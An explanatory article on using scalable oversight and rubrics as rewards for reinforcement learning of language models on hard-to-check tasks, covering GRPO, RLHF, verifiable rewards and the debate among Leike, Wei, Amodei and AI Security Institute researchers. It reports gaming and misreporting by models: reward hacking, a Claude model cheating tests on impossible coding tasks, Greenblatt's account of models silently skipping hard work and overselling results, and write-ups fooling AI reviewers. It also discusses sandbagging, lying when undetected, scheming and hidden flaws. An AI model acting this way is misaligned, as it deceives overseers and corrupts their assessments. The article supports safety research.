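# Scalable oversight as a reward for training AI on tasks that are hard to check

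## What a reward is and why mathematics and code came first

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. One of the main ways developers then train it further is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. So far, reinforcement learning has improved language models most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Much valuable work can't be checked this way. For example, no program can determine whether a research plan is promising, or whether an experiment supports its designers' conclusion. Some researchers think the lack of a score for such work is the main obstacle to further progress.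 Scalable oversight, which began as a research topic in AI safety, covers methods that let a limited supervisor judge work too difficult or too plentiful to judge unaided, so it might also provide rewards for training.

### How a score changes a model

A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), shows the mechanism well. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy answers the same question several times, 64 times in DeepSeek's original runs. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so the answers differ. Each answer gets a reward, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

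advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. An answer with a positive advantage scored above its group's average, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in that answer a little more probable. A negative advantage has the opposite effect, and a larger advantage produces a larger adjustment. Two safeguards keep training stable: a cap on how much each update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. The updated policy then answers new questions, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. The older algorithm, PPO, needed a second network of about the policy's size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

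Suppose the policy writes four programs and the first and last pass their unit tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. (Had all four passed, or all four failed, every advantage would be zero and the question would teach nothing.)

Now suppose the policy writes four essays, and an AI judge, meaning a language model that scores or compares outputs, gives them 0.82, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.83. The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is about 0.016, so the advantages are about +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 and +1.26. The top essay beat the bottom one by only 0.04, yet it gets a larger advantage than a program that passed its tests while others failed, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the information that the essays were nearly equal.

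That becomes a problem if the four points are only noise in the grading, which may often be the case. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.1 to grade short stories and found that independent gradings of a single piece varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. The noise in one grade is therefore about as large as the range of the four essay scores. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models how the judge's random error passes directly into the advantage and can flip its sign. If the four essays truly differ by the amounts above, and the judge adds independent noise of 4.5 points, then an essay one standard deviation better than its group gets a push in the right direction about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging six gradings of each essay raises the figure to about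 84%, but takes six times as much compute for grading.

Training runs partly support this. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compared GRPO with and without the division on open-ended prompts, using a learned reward model (a model trained to predict the score or preference that a person would give). Dropping the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares answers, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error bars just overlap. In mathematics, with rewards of 0 or 1, the division made little difference. *AlphaBet* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting, where the reward grades the probability that the model assigns to an outcome. In paired runs that differed only in the division, the probabilities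 became too extreme with it, while the share of correct top choices stayed about the same.

Pass/fail rewards avoid this problem because their standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5 in a group of eight answers that disagree at all, so dividing by it rescales everything by roughly the same amount. The standard deviation of fractional rewards has no such minimum. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives the example of a recommendation task where the reward for an item is the share of 40 people who named it. A hit on an item that one person named can earn the same advantage as a hit on an item that all 40 named. The paper calls this a worst case, not the typical outcome. One small model's run did diverge, but another, with a control on output length, trained normally.

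Dropping the division also has a drawback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that it gives less weight to hard questions on which only a few answers succeed, and those may be the questions with the most to teach. The division can be fixed, but if a judge cannot reliably tell the four essays apart, its scores provide little information about them, however they are processed afterwards.

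### From human preference to programs

Reinforcement learning had its early successes in games, which have a built-in score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observed that most real tasks have no such score, because the goal exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the task done. They proposed learning the reward by training a model on a person's feedback, then training the policy against that model. This approach assumes that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it, an assumption that still underlies the whole field. They acknowledged that checking a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as finding it, but thought the assumption holds again once the answer must come with an explanation. For work too complex for a person to evaluate directly, they suggested that models trained this way could help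 the person evaluate the next model, an early form of scalable oversight.

The approach became reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, when it was applied to language models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI used the same method in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

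AI feedback uses a language model instead of people to judge answers. A well-known early example is Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers using written principles. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes a later one. To train a reward model for helpfulness, the company had an earlier model compare each pair of answers four times, shuffling the order because judges tend to favour answers in a particular position. It kept only pairs with a clear gap between the answers, which left 66,000 comparisons.

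For mathematics and code, the same project used a program instead of a learned judge to compute the reward, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In mathematics, the policy puts its final answer in a box and a rule compares it with the known answer. In code, a compiler runs the policy's program against test cases. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. GRPO does not require a program-computed reward. DeepSeek's first runs with the algorithm, a year earlier, had scored mathematics with a trained reward model.

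The scale of the run explains much of the appeal of grading by program. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million answers to grade. At one minute per answer, a single full-time grader would need more than forty years. A program costs almost nothing to run, grades fast enough for training to wait for the results, and applies the same standard to every answer. Grading also requires no judgment, because the program only checks whether the number in the box matches the correct one.

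DeepSeek's further reason was that its learned reward models had proved open to reward hacking in large runs, where the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. When the company later added preference rewards for general helpfulness, it used them only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead to hacking. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Over the training stage that included those 400 steps, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and on Arena-Hard from 75.6 to 92.3. The Arena-Hard gain is weaker evidence of improvement, because DeepSeek had labelled its training comparisons using Arena-Hard's own prompt format, so the benchmark and the reward were partly the same.

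Programs can be gamed too. A test suite covers only some inputs, and code that handles only those inputs will pass. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on training with verifiable rewards, describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Models show related behavior after training. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Those tasks are an extreme case, because cheating is the only way to pass. But Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes milder versions in ordinary use, where models oversell their work, play down problems and falsely claim to have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks. Still, a test's failures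 are comparatively easy to find and fix. An engineer can read the code, see the special case and add a test. When a judge prefers the worse of two essays, there may be no such specific flaw to find.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, which they credit to Jan Leike. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

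Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can easily tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is difficult to write down exactly what makes the answer right. The problem is what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main examples are research tasks, such as deciding what a set of results implies about how an AI system will behave outside the experiment. They also cite nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed without evidence that light was carried by a medium called the luminiferous aether. Experiments eventually corrected that error, but a reward has to be right during training.

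Researchers can disagree about where a given task falls, as they do with creative or expository writing. DeepSeek names it as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build. Bowkis and colleagues class it as fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can give a reliable training signal. Both can be right, because a reader may judge a story well while a model trained to imitate that reader remains easy to fool, and the model has to grade the millions of outputs.

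### Too few experts, or experts who are wrong

This suggests two different reasons why judging is hard. The first, which Ye and Benton study, is that competent judges exist but their time is scarce. In their experiments, training directly on an expert's grades took on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. No small group of specialists could supply that many, so a proxy reward that needs less expert time has to stand in for most of the grades. The simplest proxy is an AI judge with a general instruction to give a score. A rubric makes the instruction specific by giving the judge a written list of criteria, usually weighted, to check one by one or together. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. A generative reward model is a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it gives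 a verdict.

To measure how well a proxy replaces the expert, Ye and Benton use the performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023:

PGR = (performance with the method − baseline) / (best achievable performance − baseline)

A PGR of 0% means that the method added nothing, and 100% means that it did as well as the best available supervision. In Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment, training directly on the expert's grades raised the average grade by 39 points out of 100. A method that gains 13 points there has recovered a third of the gap. (Their "expert" was a stronger language model, which made it affordable to find the ceiling.)

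In the second case, the experts have enough time but still get the answer wrong. Averaging more gradings removes random noise but not a shared bias, and a proxy that copies the experts perfectly will copy that bias too. Bowkis and colleagues add that training against such judgement makes the problem worse, because the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Fixing this requires improving the supervisor's judgement rather than data efficiency, for instance by breaking a question into parts that a person can check, or by having two models debate the answer in front of a judge.

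PGR does not distinguish the two cases when the expert's own grade defines the best achievable performance, because a policy that has learned to please a mistaken expert would score 100%. Bowkis and colleagues therefore suggest experiments on tasks that specialists can judge well and non-specialists cannot. Researchers can then use the specialists' verdict as the answer key and check whether a method brings the non-specialists closer to it.

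## Three views on what holds reinforcement learning back

Researchers broadly agree that many tasks that are hard to check lack a good reward, but they disagree about what this means for training. Some think that judging is the main obstacle to further training and that scalable oversight can remove it. Others think that models trained on enough kinds of checkable task will carry their skill over to the rest, and that researchers can make much of the rest checkable. A third group, including Bowkis and colleagues, warns that if the reward depends on a reviewer's approval, training favours errors that the reviewer misses. These groups overlap. Jan Leike, who led alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) at OpenAI before he joined Anthropic, has made arguments that support all three views.

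### Judging as the obstacle

The case for oversight is that models learn whatever developers can score, but programs can't score most kinds of valuable work. On this view, judging work is easier than producing it, so a judge with the right help can supply rewards where a program can't, and training can continue on harder tasks.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, observed that programmers used to write every program by hand, but can now state an objective, such as a reward, and let training search for a neural network that does well on it. He concluded that the key feature of a task is whether someone can check the result, because checking lets a model practise the task. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), he said that the model must be able to start again after an attempt, make a great many attempts, and receive a reward for them.

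Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), states the same idea as a rule: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes a few seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely follows the true quality, and the check can rank solutions from better to worse. Unit tests with good coverage have every property except the last. An AI judge's score for an essay is quick, easy to repeat and finely graded, but experts may disagree about what it should be, and much of it may be noise.

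Wei's explanation is that a network learns most when training can take many steps and each step carries a lot of information. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for solutions by guessing and checking. It works on problems where a computer can score every attempt, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. Wei expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. He also points out that most benchmarks were easy to check and that AI has solved most benchmarks. But benchmarks provide little evidence about the other half of his rule because, as Wei notes, those that are hard to check rarely become popular.

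Much of the work people want from AI lacks these properties. Ye and Benton name alignment research, diplomacy and moral philosophy as examples. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the common difficulty as answering a yes-or-no question without an answer key, such as whether a statement is true, whether an AI agent harmed someone during a long series of actions, or whether a piece of alignment research is good. A company can still pay people to answer many such questions. But in an earlier talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) drew the difficulty of tasks AI can do as a line that rises with progress, and the difficulty of tasks people can reliably evaluate as a line that does not. He expects RLHF to start failing where the two lines cross.

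Poor judging reduces a model's capability as well as its safety. In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike described two ways this happens when the model and the person labelling its answers know different things. If the person knows something the model can't know, such as a recent event, rewarding the right answer teaches the model to make things up. If the model knows more biology than the person, the person can't reliably reward a correct answer, and the model learns to withhold it. A better judge would let the model use more of what it already knows.

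The argument depends most on the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. Leike's fullest written case for it is *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He notes that most computer scientists believe there are many problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly but can't find quickly. He also gives everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in themselves, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it, and if those judgements were no better than chance, companies that skipped them would do better than companies that made them.

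Leike's most relevant example is academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Yet when the conference sent papers to two separate committees, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. Leike calls this level of agreement very high and compares it with the 70–80% agreement among people who labelled answers for OpenAI.

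Correcting for chance changes the comparison. Two committees that each accepted about a quarter of papers at random would still agree on about 62% of them, because both would reject most papers. Two labellers who picked the better of two answers at random would agree 50% of the time. The committees therefore covered about two fifths of the distance from chance to full agreement, and the labellers between two fifths and three fifths. Reviewers do find a real but modest signal in a few hours. However, that signal only shows that reviewers agree, not that they are right. Physicists once agreed that the luminiferous aether existed. Leike similarly limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

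He has another argument that does not depend on these figures. If alignment research were as hard to evaluate as to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again. Human research would face the same obstacle as automated research. So anyone who thinks human researchers can make progress together has to grant that they can evaluate each other's work to some degree.

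Leike and Wei both list exceptions, where a task is harder to check than to do. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a scribble is yours. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Inventing a diet takes a minute, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Leike adds that where buyers can't evaluate a product, as with nutritional supplements, the market often fills with poor ones.

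He also thinks that evaluation may be much harder when the author is trying to deceive the evaluator. A malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. Similarly, when code is too dangerous to run before someone has reviewed it, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding what is wrong with it.

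The last step is to help the evaluator. Suppose a model has written too much code for a person to find every bug. If a second model points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, the person only has to confirm the bug. Finding bugs is also easier to supervise than writing the code, so people can train the second model with ordinary human feedback and then use it to help judge the first.

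In his 2023 talk, Leike extended this into a series of levels. Level one contains the tasks that people can judge alone. Level two contains those they can judge with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, level three contains those they can judge with an assistant trained on level-two tasks, and so on. Machines would do more and more of the intellectual work of evaluation, leaving people to express their preferences. He thinks level two alone would help a lot, because it would cover all alignment research in which a person could confirm any flaws that someone pointed out.

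Leike himself pointed out a weakness in the scheme. Supervisors have to know which level a task belongs to, and a model may classify tasks more accurately than they do. If it identifies a task as too hard for its current supervisors, it can do the task badly without consequences.

Testing an assistant is hard for the same reason that training is, because nobody has the right answers. Leike's solution is for researchers to insert a flaw into a real answer, so they know which version is worse even if they don't know how good the original was. They then show each reviewer one version, give the assistant to only some of the reviewers, and count how often each group finds the flaw. The difficult part is making the flaws realistic, because if they look artificial, an assistant may learn to recognise tampering instead of errors.

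The argument needs fewer assumptions in Ye and Benton's setting, where the experts are competent but short of time. The AI judge doesn't have to help anyone evaluate work they couldn't evaluate themselves, and the expert can correct it at intervals during training. If judging is the obstacle, it should be easiest to remove here.

### Skill that carries over from checkable tasks

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks models may not need a reward for every kind of work. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he based his argument on what happened in pre-training, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of literary writing, and getting better at that writing did little to improve its handling of other kinds of text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web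 pages from across the internet, collected by following links on Reddit, and that model could do things nobody had trained it to do. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern by performing a rough linear regression.

Amodei believes reinforcement learning is now going through the same change. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. As the range of tasks widens, he expects models to get better at tasks they weren't trained on. He also reports that, on a wide variety of tasks, each doubling of training time improves performance by about the same amount. Patel pointed out that researchers have published a general law of this kind for pre-training but not for reinforcement learning.

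Patel also asked why companies spend so much on training environments for particular programs, such as Excel or Slack, if models will soon be able to learn on the job. Amodei replied that developers build these environments for the same reason they collected web pages. They want enough variety for general skill to emerge, and aren't trying to teach the model each program or document.

This fits a hypothesis that Amodei has held since 2017, when he wrote it down under the title "The Big Blob of Compute". He thinks clever new techniques matter little compared with computing power, the amount and breadth of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at large scale, and numerical stability. If he is right, more compute and a wider mix of tasks will matter more than a clever way of judging essays. But he does not rule out learned rewards, since he counts the subjective rewards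 of RLHF, along with the objective rewards of mathematics and code, among the objectives that can scale.

Amodei gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and expected models to do entire coding tasks within one or two. Most of his remaining doubt about the technology itself concerned work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing method, or writing a novel. Patel took this as a sign that Amodei did not fully believe in transfer, since people become good at both work that is easy to verify and work that isn't. Amodei answered that developers already see substantial transfer from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones, and that this was why he was almost sure. He gave no example in that exchange. Even if he turned out to be wrong, he expected transfer to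 be incomplete rather than absent.

Researchers can rely less on transfer if they can make more tasks checkable. Wei points out that they can often do this with work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or a set of tests. They make the difficult judgements once and can then reuse them millions of times in training. This doesn't always work so well. For example, a list of famous Dutch footballers would help to check answers to "name a Dutch soccer player", but a correct answer might not be on the list.

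Leike applied this approach to research in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He argues that developers may not need to solve hard fuzzy tasks before AI can do alignment research, because researchers have already made progress measurable in many areas. Work on scalable oversight uses PGR, the share of a performance gap that a method closes. Work on controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy uses automated attacks to test how well the safeguards hold. Where no such measure exists, he suggests writing a careful rubric, letting automated researchers optimise their work against it, and correcting the rubric whenever they find a way to exploit it. He thinks this could continue until the easiest way to score well is to produce something interesting.

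Anthropic's automated auditing is one such measure, applied to the very fuzzy question of whether a model behaves well. An auditing model receives a scenario, for instance that it is talking to a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A third model then judges the result. Leike says that the scores improved a great deal during 2025, and that simple changes to the training data often fixed a problem once it showed up in the scores. He calls the measure very imperfect but the best available. Models may recognise the test and behave better because of it, though Leike's best guess is that this explains only a small part of the improvement.

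That leaves research taste, the sense of which questions are worth asking, which he admits may be hard to evaluate and therefore hard to automate. He suggests training models on examples of good taste, letting them try many ideas, most of them dull, and filtering the results, and having them replicate the most interesting findings many times. Even if none of this worked, he thinks automating the engineering would still speed up research enormously, because decisions about taste take up only a small part of his team's time. By January 2026, Claude was already writing almost all of the team's research code and doing most of its transcript reading.

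Leike's optimism also depends on a modest target, which is a model about as good as human researchers at alignment research. Researchers can read and understand what such a model does because it is working in their own field. He does not expect people to evaluate the work of a superintelligence. In the same post, he reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite much of a year's work on oversight, so he recommends measurement partly as a way to proceed without that progress.

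### Errors that reviewers miss

A better judge or a better measure doesn't help if training teaches the model to exploit what it leaves out. Leike gave a simple example in his interview with Wiblin. Human feedback penalises the bugs that people find, so a model might learn to avoid all bugs or only the ones people would find. The feedback fits both lessons equally well, because they differ only in the cases that people missed. Wiblin imagined a model whose trainers catch it lying nine times in ten and praise it by mistake the tenth time. He said most people in that position would learn a general dislike of lying, but some researchers expect a model to learn to lie only when it can get away with it. Leike answered that nobody knows, and that someone should run the experiments.

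Bowkis and colleagues extend the worry to automated research. They consider a plan in which AI agents increasingly take over alignment research and help decide whether each new generation of models is safe. The agents' work is used to estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Even if the agents themselves aren't scheming and don't try to sabotage the research, as the argument assumes, the estimate may still be badly wrong. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause harm to see what it would do. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty evaluations, and judging how much the results mean is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

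Human research contains such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons they would be harder to spot in AI research. One is optimisation pressure, which means that training tends to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Human scientists also want approval, but training pushes a model much more strongly to produce work that wins it.

Another reason is that AI systems make mistakes unlike human ones. An agent might save an evaluation as "scheming_test.py", which reveals its purpose to the model being tested. A person probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer might not look for it. This mistake is easy to correct, but similar leaks could be much less obvious. Models can sometimes tell who wrote a text from very slight clues, and may pick up information in ways no reviewer would think to check.

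AI research is also likely to be more correlated, because the agents share weights, training data and often a reward model. Suppose that ten papers all suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, and it has a 20% chance of being false, the probability that they all fail is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues worry that someone could combine papers into a wildly overconfident conclusion in this way, even if each paper is sound. The volume of AI research makes this worse, because a safety assessment may draw on far more papers than before, with more hidden connections between them, and reviewers will be under pressure to read faster.

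Their last reason is that human reviewers may not understand the solution well enough to find any mistakes in it. Arguments about very capable systems could depend on new concepts, or on patterns that an AI learned from huge amounts of data.

Science normally recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and note that it works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology. It also works well for research on making AI more capable, where developers train a model, run a benchmark, adjust and repeat. Alignment research has no safe equivalent, because developers could release a dangerous model before discovering that their assessment was too optimistic. The argument is therefore strongest for research whose errors take a long time to show or do great harm, and weaker for work that can be tested quickly.

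Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks a mild version of the problem is already visible. His account from the first half of 2026 is based mostly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he says his tasks were harder to check and more open-ended than most people's. In one, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment on language models and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. The missing parts tended to be the difficult ones, where failure was likely and no program could easily check the result. But when he asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically replied at once that it hadn't.

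Greenblatt's experience with AI reviewers is directly relevant to the case for assisted judging. A second copy of the model gave a reasonable picture in straightforward cases. But write-ups sometimes persuaded reviewers that a model had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. He also found that a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor guide to progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. A reward based on those ratings would have favoured runs that cheated.

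Greenblatt suspects that the behaviour arose because graders in training notice a failed attempt more easily than a missing one, so a model gets more reward by leaving out the risky part and not mentioning the omission. This is a guess, since he did not have access to Anthropic's training, and he says it is often unclear whether a failure reflects poor incentives or limited ability. He gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, but thought it very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work.

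### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to several questions of fact, including whether a flaw in research is easy to confirm once someone points it out. A bug that crashes a program is easy to confirm, but an objection such as "this experiment tells us little about how the model would behave in use" may not be, because it takes as much judgement to assess as the original claim. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods for breaking questions into parts remove this difficulty, though they still consider scalable oversight one of the two leading remedies. Leike's second level covers a great deal of research if people can confirm most important flaws once they see them. Otherwise, more assistance will only give them more arguments they can't settle.

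Amodei and his critics agree that models have become good at some tasks that no program can check, such as writing, but they disagree about why. Amodei attributes such progress to transfer from checkable tasks. Bowkis and colleagues, who class writing as easy to supervise, reply that the improvement more likely comes from training on similar tasks with human feedback or the model's critiques of its own work. If so, the improvement is not evidence about tasks where human feedback is unreliable. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train a model only on checkable tasks and then test it on fuzzy ones.

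People also disagree about how much of research a measure can capture. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* notes that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. Leike treats taste as a small part of the work, which his team can handle separately. Bowkis and colleagues think that even the parts that look well defined require judgement. For example, someone who automates a search for bad behaviour still has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to set up the scenario and how to interpret an ambiguous result. They add that agents will eventually design the measures themselves, and that a flaw in a measure will then affect all the work that optimises for it.

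Everyone in this debate accepts that a model will eventually exploit an imperfect reward. Leike's case depends on the reward staying useful for long enough and on someone noticing when it stops. Ye and Benton's expert can notice this, but an expert who misses the same errors as the reward can't.

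## Scoring answers against written criteria

A rubric breaks the question of how good an answer is into smaller questions, such as whether a piece of medical advice gives a safe dose or warns about side effects. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists training runs that use rubrics for medical consultations, legal judgments, emotional support and research plans. Most such tasks have no answer key, so a rising score could mean that the model has become better at the task or only better at satisfying the rubric.

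### Who writes the criteria

Experts write the most trusted criteria. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 yes-or-no criteria for the 5,000 health conversations in HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that several rubric projects use as their test. At about ten criteria each, a training set of 110,000 questions would need more than a million, so many projects have a language model write them.

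Gunjal and colleagues gave a model a reference answer to each question, from an expert or a stronger model. The model then wrote a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends about 150, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The two criteria with the highest weight are applying the formula and recommending about 150. A judge needs little medical knowledge to mark an answer against this rubric, because it can look for the number. But if the reference answer is wrong, the policy will learn the same mistake from the reward.

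When the reference answer is short, the model invents most of the rubric. Another question in the same project asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and the reference answer is one sentence naming ethanol. Only one of the seven criteria comes from that sentence, and it is worth 5 of the 24 positive points. Another criterion, worth 4 points, requires an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" that the model copied from the question.

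*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection, with criteria for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, instruction-following and chat. First, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, separately write criteria for each question while looking at an example answer and a set of principles for good rubrics. Another step then merges their lists and removes duplicates. Finally, a model studies two of the highest-scoring answers and adds harder criteria that separate exceptional answers from excellent ones. For example, "is the code correct?" might become "does the code handle this particular edge case efficiently?"

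The last stage matters because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all get full marks. Even Qwen3-235B, which is much larger than the models being trained, averaged only about 0.6 out of 1 on the finished rubrics. But the three stages accounted for a fairly small part of the eventual gain. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 60.9 on HealthBench when a single model wrote its training criteria without these stages, and 66.2 with all three.

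Criteria work better when they are specific to the question. Gunjal and colleagues found that training worked less well when they applied the same four criteria (correct, complete, concise and useful) to every question than when they used criteria written for each question. In a comparison that involved no training, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that human-written criteria picked out the better of two answers more accurately when they were specific to the question.

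In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe many other sources of criteria, including differences between preferred and rejected answers, records of past failures, court judgments and academic survey papers. Some systems keep rewriting their criteria during training. Chen and colleagues also warn that a poor rubric can be worse than none, because it can mislead a judge that would otherwise have marked the answer correctly.

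### From marks to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues tested two ways of combining the marks. In the explicit form, the judge marks each criterion separately, giving 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and a formula takes the weighted average:

reward = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a question with twenty criteria doesn't count for more than a question with seven. With only one criterion, the weight cancels and the reward is the mark itself, 0 or 1. This is why a verifiable reward counts as a rubric with a single criterion.

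Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The answer mentions that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding (weight 5).
- The answer names a safer painkiller (weight 3).
- The answer suggests asking a pharmacist (weight 1).

An answer that gives the warning and suggests asking a pharmacist scores 6/9. An answer that names a safer painkiller and suggests asking a pharmacist, but leaves out the warning, scores 4/9. A long, padded answer could mention the bleeding risk, the safer painkiller and the pharmacist, then tell the patient to take ibuprofen anyway. The judge may give it 9/9 because it mentions every item.

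If these three answers formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be about −0.16, −1.14 and +1.30. Training would make the dangerous answer more likely and the sound first answer slightly less likely. This can happen even if the judge makes no mistakes, because the padded answer does mention everything on the list. A stricter first criterion, such as "advises against ibuprofen", would fix this problem, but whoever writes the rubric has to think of it in advance.

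In the implicit form, the judge sees the whole list of criteria and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1. A judge scoring the padded answer this way could notice that the answer's advice contradicts its warning and give it a 2, but nobody could trace the 2 to a particular criterion. Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from the implicit form. They found fixed weights easier to interpret, but brittle and hard to tune.

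Weighting the criteria by importance made little difference in the experiments. A model trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2% on a 1,000-question portion of HealthBench, and one trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so the extra criteria seem to have helped more than the weighting did.

Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes another model will make. Negative criteria are also awkward to mark, because an answer "meets" them by being worse. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric, for example, is a failure to mention the risks of correcting too fast. When Li and colleagues included negative criteria, the HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to judges' low accuracy on such criteria, and trained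 on positive criteria only.

Unlike a pass/fail reward, a rubric can give partial credit. If a policy succeeds on one attempt in ten, all eight answers in a group will fail about 43% of the time, but a rubric can still rank them. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) made this argument in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, where they trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades, and the explanations became four weighted criteria that a judge scores from 0 to 2. The reward combined this score with a computed measure of how well the search worked.

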